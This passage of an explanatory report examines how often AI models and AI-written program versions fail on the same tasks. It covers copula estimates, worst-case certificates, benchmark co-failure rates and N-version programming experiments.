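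The problem also arises with models that are wrong less than half the time. If three models each succeed on 90% of tasks and any two fail together on 2.65%, as in the shared-event example, all three might never fail together, or they might fail together on the full 2.65%.

Analysts often estimate how often all the AI models fail together by assuming a statistical model of how their failures are related. A common one, the single-factor Gaussian copula, assigns each AI model a hidden score on every task. The score combines a factor shared by all the models, such as how easy the task is, with a random factor specific to that model, and both follow a bell curve. An AI model fails when its score is too low. The analyst fits the copula, including the weight of the shared factor, to the observed error rate and pairwise correlation, then calculates how often all the models fail.

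Chen proves that if some failures come from an event that defeats every model at once, this method underestimates the co-failure rate, and the error grows without limit as models are added. In the shared-event example, with n backups,

co-failure rate = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816ⁿ

which never drops below 2%. In the fitted copula, each AI model keeps some chance of success however hard the task is, so with enough of them at least one almost always succeeds. Fitting the copula to the same error rate and the same pairwise co-failure gives:

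| Number of backups | All fail, with the shared event | All fail, according to the fitted copula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.65% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 2.05% | 1.06% |
| 5 | 2.00% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 2.00% | 0.05% |

The fit is perfect for a pair and wrong by a factor of 40 for ten models.

Using the wrong correlation in the copula can make the estimate much worse. The correlation between the hidden scores is about 0.40 here, while the ordinary correlation between the failures themselves is only 0.18. Putting 0.18 into the copula gives a co-failure rate of 1.65% even for the pair, where the observed rate is 2.65%. Chen says an earlier version of the paper made this mistake and so greatly exaggerated the gap in its data from real models.

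Chen also simulated models that tend to fail together on hard tasks but have no shared event that defeats them all. With 53 models, the copula's estimate was too low by a factor of about four at most. When a shared event affected 5% of tasks, the estimate was too low by a factor of more than ten million. Pairwise correlation is therefore most misleading when a few tasks are impossible for every model, and the direct remedy is to count how often such tasks occur.

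### A floor from joint measurements

Knowing how often components succeed in pairs and in threes does narrow the limits, even without a model of dependence. Imagine that a team measures the five-step pipeline with one shared event, which really succeeds 64.0% of the time. These are the success rates consistent with what the team has measured:

| What the team has measured | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
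|---|---|---|
| Each step alone | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| Each step and each pair of steps | 60.6% | 75.5% |
| Each step, each pair and each group of three | 62.4% | 64.2% |

The certificate in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* turns this idea into a guarantee. Four components can succeed or fail in 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Among all the ways of assigning probabilities to those patterns that agree with the measurements, the method finds the one in which all four components succeed least often. The true probabilities are one of these assignments, so the true success rate cannot be lower than this minimum, which is the floor. The search is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that a computer solves in milliseconds at this size.

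A simpler case with three components can be worked out by hand. Suppose each component works on 60% of tasks and each pair works together on 46.5%. The first component then works while the second fails on 13.5% of tasks, and it works while the third fails on 13.5% as well. At worst, these two sets of tasks don't overlap, which leaves 33% of tasks on which all three work. Without the pair measurements, the guaranteed minimum would be zero.

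Measured rates also have sampling error. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore replace each rate with a confidence interval, wide enough that all the intervals together contain the true rates with 95% probability. They then search over every possibility consistent with the intervals. They applied this method to four agents running the same model on the same 717 retail and finance tasks. If the measured rates were exact, the rates for single agents and pairs would put the chance that all four succeed between 50.8% and 55.7%, and adding the rates for groups of three would narrow this to between 52.7% and 53.4%. With sampling error included, the lower bound was 24.55% using single agents and pairs, and 41.16% after adding groups of three.

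This certificate covers chains, which need every component to succeed. When component failures are associated, the product rule already gives a cautious estimate of a chain's success rate. Assuming independence is dangerous for backup sets, where the useful number is the highest possible rate at which all members fail. The same search finds this rate if successes and failures are swapped. For the three 90% models, where each pair fails together on 2.65% of tasks, the maximum is again 2.65%, so pairwise measurements alone cannot guarantee that the third model adds anything.

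### When more data makes the answer worse

Fitting a copula usually gives a higher floor for the joint success rate than searching for the worst case, but the true rate can fall below that floor. For the three components that each work 60% of the time, a Gaussian copula fitted to the single and pairwise rates predicts that all three succeed on 39.2% of tasks. The worst case that matches the same rates is 33.0%. Because both match those rates, even unlimited data on single components and pairs could not distinguish between them.

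Suppose the worst case is the truth. With a small sample, an analyst reports a floor well below 39.2% to allow for sampling error, and this margin may happen to cover the copula's mistake as well. As the sample grows, the margin shrinks towards zero, but the mistake stays at 6.2 points. The reported floor settles just under 39.2%, which is too high. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated this 200 times at each sample size and checked how often a supposedly 95% reliable floor was at or below the true success rate:

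| Tasks in the sample | Floor correct when the copula is wrong | Floor correct when the copula is right |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

The certificate's floor was correct in all 1,600 simulations. The researchers deliberately picked the worst pattern, so these figures don't measure how often a copula misleads in practice. They do show that a narrow confidence interval is not evidence that its underlying model is correct.

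### Counting whole runs

The researchers could also use a much simpler calculation, because they had all four agents' results on each of the 717 tasks. All four agents succeeded on 382 tasks, or 53.3%. The exact 95% lower limit is about 50%, well above the certificate's 41.16%. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend direct counting when a team has run the whole system. The certificate is for teams that have tested components in pairs or threes but never all together.

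Direct counting can mislead if a team keeps testing and stops as soon as the result looks good. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a scoring method that remains valid even then. Suppose a team wants to show that a system succeeds more than 80% of the time. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and halves it after each failure. For a system that succeeds exactly 80% of the time, the expected multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. If the score reaches 20, the team can therefore stop and claim with 95% confidence that the system succeeds more than 80% of the time. Starting with 26 successes in a row is enough. The method scores only the final result, so it works however the components' failures overlap.

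The certificate assumes that tasks are independent of one another. If some tasks were related, so that the 717 results carried only as much information as 478 independent ones, its floor would drop from 41.2% to 38.5%. The number of patterns doubles with each component, so a fifty-step chain would have about a quadrillion, and a team would have to certify it in parts. Any such guarantee applies only to the mix of tasks, the arrangement and the model versions in the test. Upgrading one model voids the guarantee, even if the new version is better, because the new version may fail on different tasks from the old one.

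## How often do different AI models fail on the same task?

Two AI models usually fail on the same task several times as often as they would if their failures were independent. For a larger backup set, the relevant measure is the co-failure rate, the share of tasks on which every model fails. Among dozens of models, this rate has ranged from almost zero on multiple-choice questions to about 5% on open-ended mathematics. Smaller groups have failed together more often.

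### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly through their answers on two public leaderboards. The leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often both chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On HELM this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

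More accurate models agreed more often. If both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy, their expected agreement was about 14 points higher on HELM and 5 points higher on Hugging Face, after accounting for pairs from the same company.

This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. Two models that fail together on 1% of tasks and always give the same wrong answer would score 100%. Two models that fail together on 30% of tasks but never give the same wrong answer would score zero, although they are far worse backups for each other. The measure is more useful for voting, where matching wrong answers can outvote a right one.

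Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each. When two models that err independently are both wrong, they would choose the same wrong option 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5% of the time.

Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring co-failure by simulating hiring, with models rating how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random and each interviewed the top quarter, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. The 20% figure is not a failure rate, since accurate models would also reject the same unsuitable applicants. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks and found that people rarely got an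 unfavourable result from every model, although the models were clearly similar.

### When every model fails

Chen proved that pairwise correlation cannot determine the co-failure rate, and also measured that rate directly. The largest pool had 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open models.

| Test | Models | Tasks on which all failed | Co-failure rate | 95% interval |
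|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-Hard) | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| Science, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

The intervals are wide because there were so few tasks on which every model failed. One more or one fewer such task would change the programming rate by 1.6 points. The pools also differ in size, and adding a model can never raise the co-failure rate, so the table does not show that models fail together more on code than on mathematics.

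Even so, models fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. The 18 models solved 45% of the programming problems on average. If they had failed independently, all 18 would have failed on at most one problem in 47,000, but they all failed on one in 13.

The co-failure rate also limits how much backups can add to the best single component. The best model failed on 16.4% of the MATH-500 problems, and nearly a third of those were problems that none of the other 66 models solved. On code, five of the best model's eleven failures were on problems that no other model solved.

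Some of this co-failure may come from how the tests were set up. Chen excluded model versions built purely for extended reasoning, which might have solved some of the problems. A faulty answer key can also make every model appear to fail. For code, Chen guarded against this by keeping only problems whose published Python solution passed the same tests, which cut the set from 140 problems to 63.

### How guessing hides co-failure

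The science questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology with four options each. When the models were given the options, each of 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers. All 18 failed on 10 of the 79 questions that had a complete set of graded answers.

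Guessing can explain much of this difference. If 52 models cannot solve a four-option question and each picks an answer at random, the chance that all of them miss is 0.75⁵², or about one in three million, so at least one will almost certainly seem to have solved it. This would not help a real system, because it would have no reason to choose the lucky guess over the wrong ones.

The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Eleven models answered both versions, and their average score fell from 66% to 51%. A model that solves 55% of the questions and guesses on the rest would score 55% + 45%/4 = 66%, so guessing could account for about 11 of the 15 points. The options may also help a model check its work or rule out answers.

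The size of the effect on co-failure is less certain. The multiple-choice pool had almost three times as many models, which lowers its rate regardless of format. Five language models graded the free-response answers by majority vote, and the free-response rate also depends on that rule. It rises to 24.1% if an answer counts as right only when all five accept it, and falls to 3.8% if one acceptance is enough. Chen left out questions for which some answers were missing, and these were harder than the rest, so the true rate may be higher than 12.7%.

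Other question sets also contain few questions that every model gets wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, or 1.3%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all 15 models missed the same 1.6% of questions, and in *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, there was only one question out of 359 that every model missed. These rates are above zero partly because real models do not guess at random. When models got a question on Colombian law wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

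Models can fail together often even when a task has few possible answers. *Taxi* (2026) tested four agents on 2,737 warnings from software that scans code for security flaws. The agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, decided whether each warning was real. All four were wrong on 574 warnings, or 21%, compared with about 120 if their errors had been independent. Four random guesses would all be wrong only 6% of the time. One software project accounted for about half of the shared errors, but without it the agents still failed together nearly five times as often as expected.

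### Two copies of one model

Failures overlap most when the same model is used twice. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a 90% overlap between the failures of two copies in an experiment of 18,000 missions. They registered their hypotheses and sample size in advance. The missions were simulated retail and financial jobs, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and ordinary code scored every result.

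In each mission, one agent handed its work to a second. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B. The second ran on the same model in 6,000 missions, on Ministral 8B (a smaller model from the same company) in another 6,000, and on Google's Gemma 3 12B in the rest.

| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, when either does | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
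| Mistral Small 24B | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79.4% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It would be 1 if failures were independent. Unlike the percentage beside it, the odds ratio does not fall just because one model fails more often than the other.

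Using a different model clearly weakened the association between failures, but choosing one from a different company did not clearly weaken it further. The odds ratio for the two Mistral models was about 1.2 times that for Mistral and Gemma, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 1.7. In one of two smaller tests with other arrangements, changing the company did lower the odds ratio. The experiment used only one substitute from each company, so it cannot show whether companies matter in general.

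A weaker association between two models' failures does not guarantee fewer joint failures. Ministral 8B fails so often that replacing the second copy of Mistral Small with it raised the share of missions on which both agents failed. Replacing the copy with Gemma, which failed about as often as the copy, lowered that share by about three percentage points, to 33.1%. If the two agents had failed independently, the share would have been 14%.

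In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can also cause the second's, so Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested agents that worked separately. Two copies of Mistral Small that never saw each other's output still both failed on 83% to 85% of the missions where at least one failed, so most of the overlap in failures does not depend on the handoff.

Handoffs can also pass on good work. In a smaller test where Grok 4.5 went first and Mistral Small second, Mistral's failure rate was 6%, compared with 37% when it followed another copy of itself, probably because it received better work. Grok failed on 33 of 1,901 missions, and Mistral failed on all 33 too.

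The models in the main experiment were small, failed often, and ran at a setting that makes a model's answers vary little from run to run. But Chen found a similar contrast among stronger models. Errors in repeated answers from one model correlated at 0.80, while the errors of six different models of similar accuracy correlated at 0.42 on average.

### Stronger models

The most capable models make fewer errors, but their errors are more correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 comparisons, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their average error correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models.

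A higher correlation does not mean more joint failures. If two judges fail at rates f₁ and f₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both fail at the rate

f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

Putting the study's averages into this formula gives rough estimates for the five open models and for six strong ones, the three above and three versions of Gemini:

| Pair of judges | Failure rates | Error correlation | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, estimated |
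|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small open models | 34% and 34% | 0.20 | 11.6% | 16.0% |
| Two strong models | 11% and 11% | 0.44 | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| One of each | 11% and 34% | 0.07 | 3.7% | 4.8% |

The strong pair has the highest correlation, but its models fail together only a third as often as those in the weak pair. A small open model also seems to be at least as good a backup for a strong model as a second strong model, provided the system can tell which model is right. That is hard when the small model is wrong a third of the time.

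*FinGREAT* (2026) reports results for still newer models, which sorted 483 passages from financial documents into categories. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each got 35 passages wrong, and 27 of these were the same. If their errors were independent, they would have shared two or three. Using both models would lower the failure rate only from 7.2% to 5.6%, even if an acceptable answer were always chosen when either model gave one. There were only two passages that all 44 models got wrong, so for at least 25 of the 27 that both leading models missed, some other model gave an acceptable answer, though perhaps by luck.

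### Different companies, similar errors

Buying models from different companies is an obvious way to look for independence, but it seems to help only a little:

| Comparison | Same company or family | Different ones |
|---|---|---|
| Chen: error correlation on mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen: error correlation on harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues: error correlation of strong judges | 0.40 | 0.42 |
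| *FinGREAT*: passages both got wrong, as a share of those either got wrong | 64% (two Qwen models) | 63% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |

Kim and colleagues found a somewhat clearer effect on how often two models agreed when both were wrong. Coming from the same company added 7 points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM, and sharing a basic architecture added another 8 on Hugging Face. Models from different companies can also behave almost identically. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Using more model families does not necessarily make errors more independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven families provided about as much information as two independent ones.

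How differently two models write may be a more useful guide to whether they will fail on the same task. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts by compressing them like computer files. Two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together. Tieman and Markou corrected for how often each character appears, then checked whether models with similar patterns also gave the same wrong answers on ten other benchmarks.

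The pairs with the most similar writing patterns scored 0.17 and the least similar pairs scored 0.09, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Differences in the meaning of the responses had almost no effect by themselves. The association with writing patterns was weak, but it went in the same direction on all ten benchmarks after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. A designer could use writing patterns to choose which pairs to test, but would still need to test them.

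### Hard tasks or shared flaws

Models can fail together because a task is too hard for all of them, because they have learned the same mistake, or because they receive the same misleading input. The remedy depends on the cause, even when the co-failure rate is the same. A model with different training might not have learned the mistake, but changing models will rarely help if the input is misleading.

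Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the two leaderboards to see how much of the agreement comes from hard questions. They estimated a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model, used these to predict how often each model should be right, and measured the correlation that remained. It was much smaller than in the earlier analysis, and slightly negative for some pairs. On this reading, models mostly fail together because some questions are hard.

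The difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers, so if all the models have learned the same false fact, every question that depends on it will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the remaining correlation between them almost vanished, and it grew again as they added other companies' models. They also prove that hidden differences between tasks can explain any pattern of joint failures without any direct link between the models, so records of right and wrong answers alone cannot establish whether such a link exists. On Hugging Face, however, the models clustered by developer and family, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence that something beyond difficulty contributes to joint failures.

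Hossain and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by estimating difficulty from the small open models. Controlling for it hardly changed the correlation between the strong models on one dataset, and lowered it only from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. Most of the strong models' shared errors are therefore on comparisons that are not hard for weak models. Some of those comparisons may be hard in ways that affect only strong models, or may have the wrong answer marked as correct.

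Matching wrong answers can be better evidence of a shared cause than failure on the same task alone, because models that fail only because a calculation is too hard have little reason to arrive at the same wrong number. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), 27 of 48 runs returned the same wrong value on a problem about effective gravity, and 21 left out the same factor on a problem about water vapour. The researchers had first excluded problems with ambiguous wording or conflicting published formulas. The most likely explanation is that the models learned the same mistakes from similar training material, although nobody isolated the training data. These two problems were among the worst in the set, so they do not show how common such mistakes are.

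Training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, does not seem to be responsible for the correlation between models' errors. When Hossain and colleagues used it to train three small models further, the average error correlation between the resulting judges fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The result may not apply to much larger models.

Shared inputs are easier to change. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) detected no link between one model's errors on different questions when the model drew each answer independently. The errors became linked when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Gorecki and Hardt found that rewording the prompt made a single model's predictions more varied. Giving each backup its own prompt is therefore easy to try, but neither result shows how much it would reduce how often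 the backups fail together. In the experiment with security warnings, all four agents also used the same search tools and had the same 20-step limit, which may have led them to miss the same evidence.

In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, all 37 models chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 of the 37 did so on six others. Some of this agreement arose because the answer key was wrong.

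Other tasks really are too hard for every model in a test, although newer models may solve them. In 2025, when GPT-5 was a leading model, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported on a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Over repeated runs, the share of problems that GPT-5 had solved at least once appeared to level off below 50%. All available runs of all models together had solved 57%, so the co-failure rate was 43%. Epoch AI estimated that even with many more runs, the same models would have solved less than 70%.

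## Do several AI-written versions of a program protect against bugs?

Software engineers tested whether redundant components make the same mistakes long before language models could write code. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, several programmers write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The programs all run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. Three such programs form a 2-of-3 system. Three copies of one program would not protect against bugs, since every copy would contain the same ones, so the method depends on separate authors making mistakes that show up on different inputs.

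Writing N versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one, so for decades few projects outside safety-critical fields such as aviation and railways could justify it. Coding agents have made extra versions cheap. Studies from 2026 suggest that a vote among AI-written versions corrects most failures that occur in only one version, but few that come from a shared misunderstanding.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

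In the best-known test of the idea, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Given a set of radar readings, the program checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared bugs. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

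The individual programs were good, with six never failing and the average program failing on about 700 of the million inputs. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Using programs from two universities did not prevent this, since the shared bugs all appeared in programs from both.

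Programs with the same bug did not always fail together. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different result once the computer rounds the numbers. This made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but the bug made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Another mistake was to omit one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37.

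Different bugs can also make several programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson's later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, reports that many joint failures came from bugs that looked unrelated, sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. To predict how well a vote will work, one therefore has to count the inputs on which the programs fail together rather than the bugs they share.

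### Linked failures do not make voting useless

Voting greatly reduced failures among the programs behind the 1986 result, although some engineers, particularly in the United States, took that result as a reason not to use N-version programming. The average single program failed on 700 inputs in a million, while the average trio failed on about 40, a reduction of about 94%. If failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed on only about one, a reduction of 99.8%.

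That is an average, but a developer builds only one system. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that some of the trios were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

Avizienis argued that a more rigorous development process would have eliminated most of the bugs. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs, which used a process close to the one Avizienis favoured. In that experiment, single programs failed on 0.6% of inputs and groups of three on 0.02%, and the failures were again not independent. Knight and Leveson warned engineers against relying on multi-version programming for extreme reliability, such as the one failure per billion hours expected of critical aircraft systems, but they never said engineers should avoid it.

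Some systems use several versions only to detect errors. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and disconnected the system if the programs' outputs differed too much. Swedish railways turned signals red when two programs gave different outputs. Neither system had to determine which program was right, but both would miss an error if the two programs made the same one.

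### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if their authors work completely independently. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible authors whose program would fail on input x, which measures how difficult that input is. Two independently written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

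both fail: E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the rate at which both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance Var(θ) measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty, and it is never negative. It plays the same role as the covariance c in the formula for two backups with a shared cause. Failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult, which almost never happens. When one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

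Littlewood and colleagues give a small invented example:

| Share of inputs | Share of programs that fail on them |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.4% | 60% |
| 0.45% | 70% |
| 0.05% | 30% |

A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.37%, about a hundred times the 0.0034% expected if they failed independently. If the correct output were always selected whenever either program produced it, the pair would still fail less often than a single program. But a majority vote of three programs fails on 0.63% of inputs, slightly more than one program alone. Most failures in this example happen on inputs where more than half of all programs fail, so adding more programs raises the vote's failure rate towards 0.85%, the share of such inputs.

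Voting can also help much less than independence would predict when each input defeats only a small share of programs. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population in which the average program fails on 0.02% of inputs and no input defeats more than 10% of programs. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the failure rate of a vote below one in a billion, but in this population it takes seventeen.

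The argument assumes that all authors find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs that come from different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties under methods A and B, then

both fail: E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose half of all inputs test arithmetic and half test geometry. Programs written with method A fail on 10% of the arithmetic inputs and 2% of the geometry inputs, while programs written with method B do the reverse. Every program fails on 6% of inputs overall. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.36% of inputs. Two A programs both fail on 0.52%, while an A program and a B program both fail on 0.20%.

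Developers can't count on finding two methods with opposite weaknesses. A second method may also produce programs so unreliable that two programs from the better method would have been safer. In a 2-of-3 vote, mixing methods can make the system less reliable even when all the methods are equally reliable on average. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix in that case.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

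In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and used 23 models across these tools. Each combination of tool and model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 attempts. Forty-eight passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers ran those programs on a million random inputs.

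Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, including all 11 from Codex. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. This ratio of 3.7 understates the link between failures, because the worst program failed so often that its failures would coincide with others fairly often by chance. Without that program, only about 31 joint failures would be expected under independence. Within each language, where there were fewer programs to overlap by chance, the observed number of joint failures was between 17 and 155 times the expected number.

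The paper's counts fit together exactly if 18 programs, including the worst one, failed on the same 419 inputs and two others failed together on another 10. On every other input, at most one program failed. The main shared mistake involved two of the fifteen launch conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, if the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through them is far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

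Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible trios. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios, and 11,844 trios never failed. Most of those trios owed this to having at least two programs that never failed by themselves, which are enough to win every vote:

| Programs in the trio that never fail by themselves | Number of trios | Trios that never fail |
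|---|---|---|
| Three | 2,925 | 2,925 |
| Two | 7,371 | 7,371 |
| One | 5,670 | 1,512 |
| None | 1,330 | 36 |

The top two rows contain 10,296 of the 11,844 faultless trios, or 87%. The remaining 1,548 each have at least two programs with bugs, but those programs never fail on the same input. N-version programming is supposed to work this way, but these trios make up only 9% of all trios.

Much of the fall from 387 to 131 is also due to one program. Without it, single programs average 173 failures and trios average 123, so voting removes 29% of failures instead of 66%. Voting is very good at overruling one unusually bad program, but it does much less about the shared geometric mistake, and 17 of the remaining 47 programs still fail on the same 419 inputs. In the full set of 48, 18 programs fail on those inputs, so a randomly chosen program has a 37.5% chance of failing on them, and a trio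 still fails 31% of the time. Because fewer than half of the programs fail on these inputs, adding versions does help, but slowly, and a group of five still fails 27% of the time.

Voting reduced failures about seventeenfold for the students' programs in 1986, but only threefold for the AI-written ones. The AI-written programs were better to begin with, but their remaining bugs overlapped more. The students' joint failures usually involved two to four of the 27 programs, while the main group of AI failures involved 18 of 48.

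Changing the language or the tool made only a modest difference. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 55% of pairs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 63% of pairs in the same language. The figures were 55% for pairs made with different tools and 65% for pairs made with the same tool. These results come from one task, with one program from each combination, so another run might produce quite different counts.

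### Different models help more than different prompts

In a study covering many more tasks, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They prompted the models in three ways: asking directly, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and asking for an unconventional solution. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated votes among groups of the remaining programs. A group counted as correct on a problem only if a majority of its programs passed every test.

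Reliability rose from 88% for single programs to 90% for trios and 91% for groups of five. Trios realised 43% of the gain that independence would have allowed, and groups of five 44%. The share depended mainly on whether the programs came from different models:

| What varies within the trio | Gain realised when it is the same | Gain realised when it is mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
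| Language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompting style | 41% | 44% |

Asking one model for an unconventional solution is the easiest way to get another version, but it hardly made failures more independent. The choice of models mattered more. Voting among programs from GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models whose failures overlapped least, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. For one pair of weak models, a group of five programs did worse than its average member.

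Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs made the same basic error of using only overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring where things were on it. The researchers call this an illusion of diversity. Such variety can still help a vote, as it did for the students who compared cosines, because programs based on the same misunderstanding can fail on different inputs. But failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values, than on ordinary ones.

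No combination of models beat the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS 120B, was right 97% of the time in a vote, while GPT-OSS alone was right 98% of the time. If a developer already knows which model is best, adding votes from weaker ones can lower accuracy. The interceptor experiment supports this, since any of the 11 Codex programs would have been at least as good as every trio.

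However, a developer often doesn't know in advance which program is best. Finding out took a million tests and a trusted reference, and a developer who already has a program that is always right doesn't need another. Littlewood and colleagues describe diversity as insurance against ending up with an unusually unreliable program, and the vote in the repeated experiment helped most in that case.

Another argument for several versions is that improving a single one gets more expensive, because testing removes the common bugs and leaves rarer ones that are harder to find. Littlewood and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment in which a second version, used when a check rejected the first one's result, masked about 70% of failures. *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?* (Hatton, 1997) reanalysed the Knight and Leveson data and suggested that several average versions may well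 beat one good one, by a margin that grows as the versions improve. The Coimbra results are evidence against this for current AI-written code, but the study did not include the largest models or test whether spending the same money on testing would have helped more.

Contest problems are also an easy case in that they are small, self-contained and clearly specified. Nogueira and colleagues expect failures in larger, messier software to be no more independent.

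### When the specification is wrong

In N-version programming, several programs implement the same specification and vote on the output. If the specification gives the wrong safety limit, every correctly written program will apply that limit. The vote will be unanimous, so the user will get no warning. The specification therefore has to be right, just as the shared plan does in a pipeline with backups at every step.

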